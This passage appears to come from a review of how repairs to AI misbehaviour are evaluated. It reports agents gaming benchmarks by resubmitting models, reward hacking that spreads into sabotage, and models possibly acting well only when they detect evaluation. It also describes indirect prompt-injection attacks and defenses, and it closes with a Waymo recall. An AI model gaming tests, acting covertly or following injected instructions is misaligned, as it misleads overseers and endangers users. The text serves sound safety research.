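The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the unrepaired model for all ten failures.

The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those benchmarks became validation data. They ran a fresh test with Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation, as did models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large trained with the same methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so a blind spot shared by Claude models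 could affect both the repair and the test.

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's rank on the agents' benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. The upper half may have improved little because the agents were fitting their benchmarks, or because the small models were already close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations.

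A further experiment shows the importance of using several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods also brought almost no average improvement on the others. A single benchmark can also reward a model for refusing everything. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the methods that researchers rejected for making models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%.

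The reported repairs also lowered scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten is hard to explain that way. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if the margins of error around a model's old and new scores on a general-ability test no longer overlapped. On IFEval, with 200 questions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. Anthropic's summary says that the repairs worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that the chosen methods preserve general capability, but the researchers later changed this to "largely preserves".

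The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The reported repairs include none of the 39.

### Why the comparison with human researchers is indirect

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose repairs for seven of the failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and had published on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

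But the agents saw every score and could try again, while the human researchers never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it is too high. The geometric mean probably widened the gap, because an idea scored zero if one benchmark didn't improve, and the human researchers had no chance to correct theirs. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero.

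On deception, Anthropic compares 85% of the gap closed by the agents with 20% for six human proposals, but the 20% is the humans' average. The lead is much smaller when the best methods are compared, since Anthropic says Claude's was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, but they see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents try many methods cheaply, and people refine the promising ones. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

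### Failures that have no benchmark

In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier audits. Anthropic's full training also has aims beyond fixing these ten failures.

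In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues reply that they judge their repairs by benchmarks fixed in advance, not by anyone's impression of the work. This is a good answer for failures that people can already measure, but Chen and colleagues accept that it doesn't help with new or rare ones.

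Anthropic has had this problem with its own models. After cybersecurity incidents involving them in 2026, it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests may catch a repeat, but Anthropic could write them only because it now knew what to look for.

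### Repairs that work in chat but not in agentic tasks

Safety training can also fix a failure in one setting and leave it in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things the training had not rewarded, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

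The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes several steps on its own.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose every input carries a mark that shows whether it comes from a chat, and the team adds balanced counterexamples only to the chat data. The best classifier then follows the robust feature in chats and still follows the spurious one everywhere else. Once the spurious feature is mostly reversed, the classifier scores 80% in chats and 10% outside them, so testing only on chats would make the repair look complete.

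MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other bad behaviour.

Narrow failures don't always spread this way. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar ones, but it did not become broadly misaligned. That experiment used only reinforcement learning, whereas the Anthropic study also trained some models on documents about cheating. The studies may differ in other important ways, so it is unclear what causes a narrow failure to spread.

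### When a model recognises the test

A repair can also appear to work because the model detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers don't share. It is hard to observe, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it or deliberately doing badly on a test.

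Researchers taught models a written set of principles against covert action and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

This is a stronger test on unfamiliar tasks than most in the repair literature. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like an evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being evaluated and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

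As an extreme case, suppose training only taught the model to recognise 97% of tests and behave perfectly in those. It would still act covertly in 13% of the other 3%, for a measured rate of 0.39%, almost exactly the published figure. In real use, where nothing looked like a test, the rate would still be 13%. This may not have happened, but the drop alone can't rule it out. In the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

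### Training against prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a language model will read, such as an email. A model that treats them as if they came from its user may send private information to the attacker. Developers respond with adversarial training on text instead of pixels.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair loop that Google DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5. The team wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools, then had automated attackers search for prompt injections that succeeded. For each successful injection, the team generated a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. It trained the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning.

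The email tool appeared in the training data, while the calendar tool was kept for testing. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when three automated methods designed them specifically for the model under test.

| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
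| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points. Two of the three methods also did much worse against the tool left out of training, but the third still succeeded almost every time. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's. The comparison is also between two generations of model, so it can't isolate the effect of the training.

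The model appeared much more robust when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts that contained injections designed for Gemini 2.0 and involved five tools absent from training, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the newly designed attacks. Tests with old attacks had likewise overstated KataGo's robustness.

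In the hardest case, a plain warning in the prompt not to reveal private information did more than the training, cutting the 94.6% figure to 6.2%. The older, untrained model was at 10.8% with the same warning, so training contributed only the last 4.6 points. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want a model to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple tests, in which the attacker needs just one extra action. They used the same three attack methods in training and testing, so the results don't measure protection against other methods. They recommend several layers of defence, some outside the model.

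OpenAI runs a similar loop on the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before revising the injection, which outside attackers cannot do. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and adjusts the monitoring and instructions around the agent. By the time of publication, OpenAI had released one such update to all Atlas users.

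OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update and no results on attacks kept out of training. Its account shows that the loop finds failures and leads to changes, but without these results outsiders can't judge how well the changes work. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Outsiders can check a repair more easily when the failure happens on a public road. In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses.

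Waymo explained the cause in a recall report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its cars were already designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. This is a repair-loop failure because an update to one part of the system broke behaviour in another.

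Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the formal recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the new software but did not describe the tests.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, the cars still had an error slice around stopped school buses.

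Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates. Those five are ambiguous evidence about the fix, because some of the cars may not have had the update yet. In January, however, a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall, and federal investigators documented one such violation.

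On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport-accident investigator. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

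Cars running the recalled software would stop and then wrongly move on by themselves. In this case, the car stopped and sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. The repair may have worked as designed, but the car and its human support together still failed at the same task. A test of the software alone would have missed this failure. It is also unclear whether violations became rarer, because neither the recall report nor the investigators' account gives the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update.

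By 3 March the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and it was also investigating an incident on 14 January. In May, Waymo filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), because on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, a fault that no test around school buses would have found.
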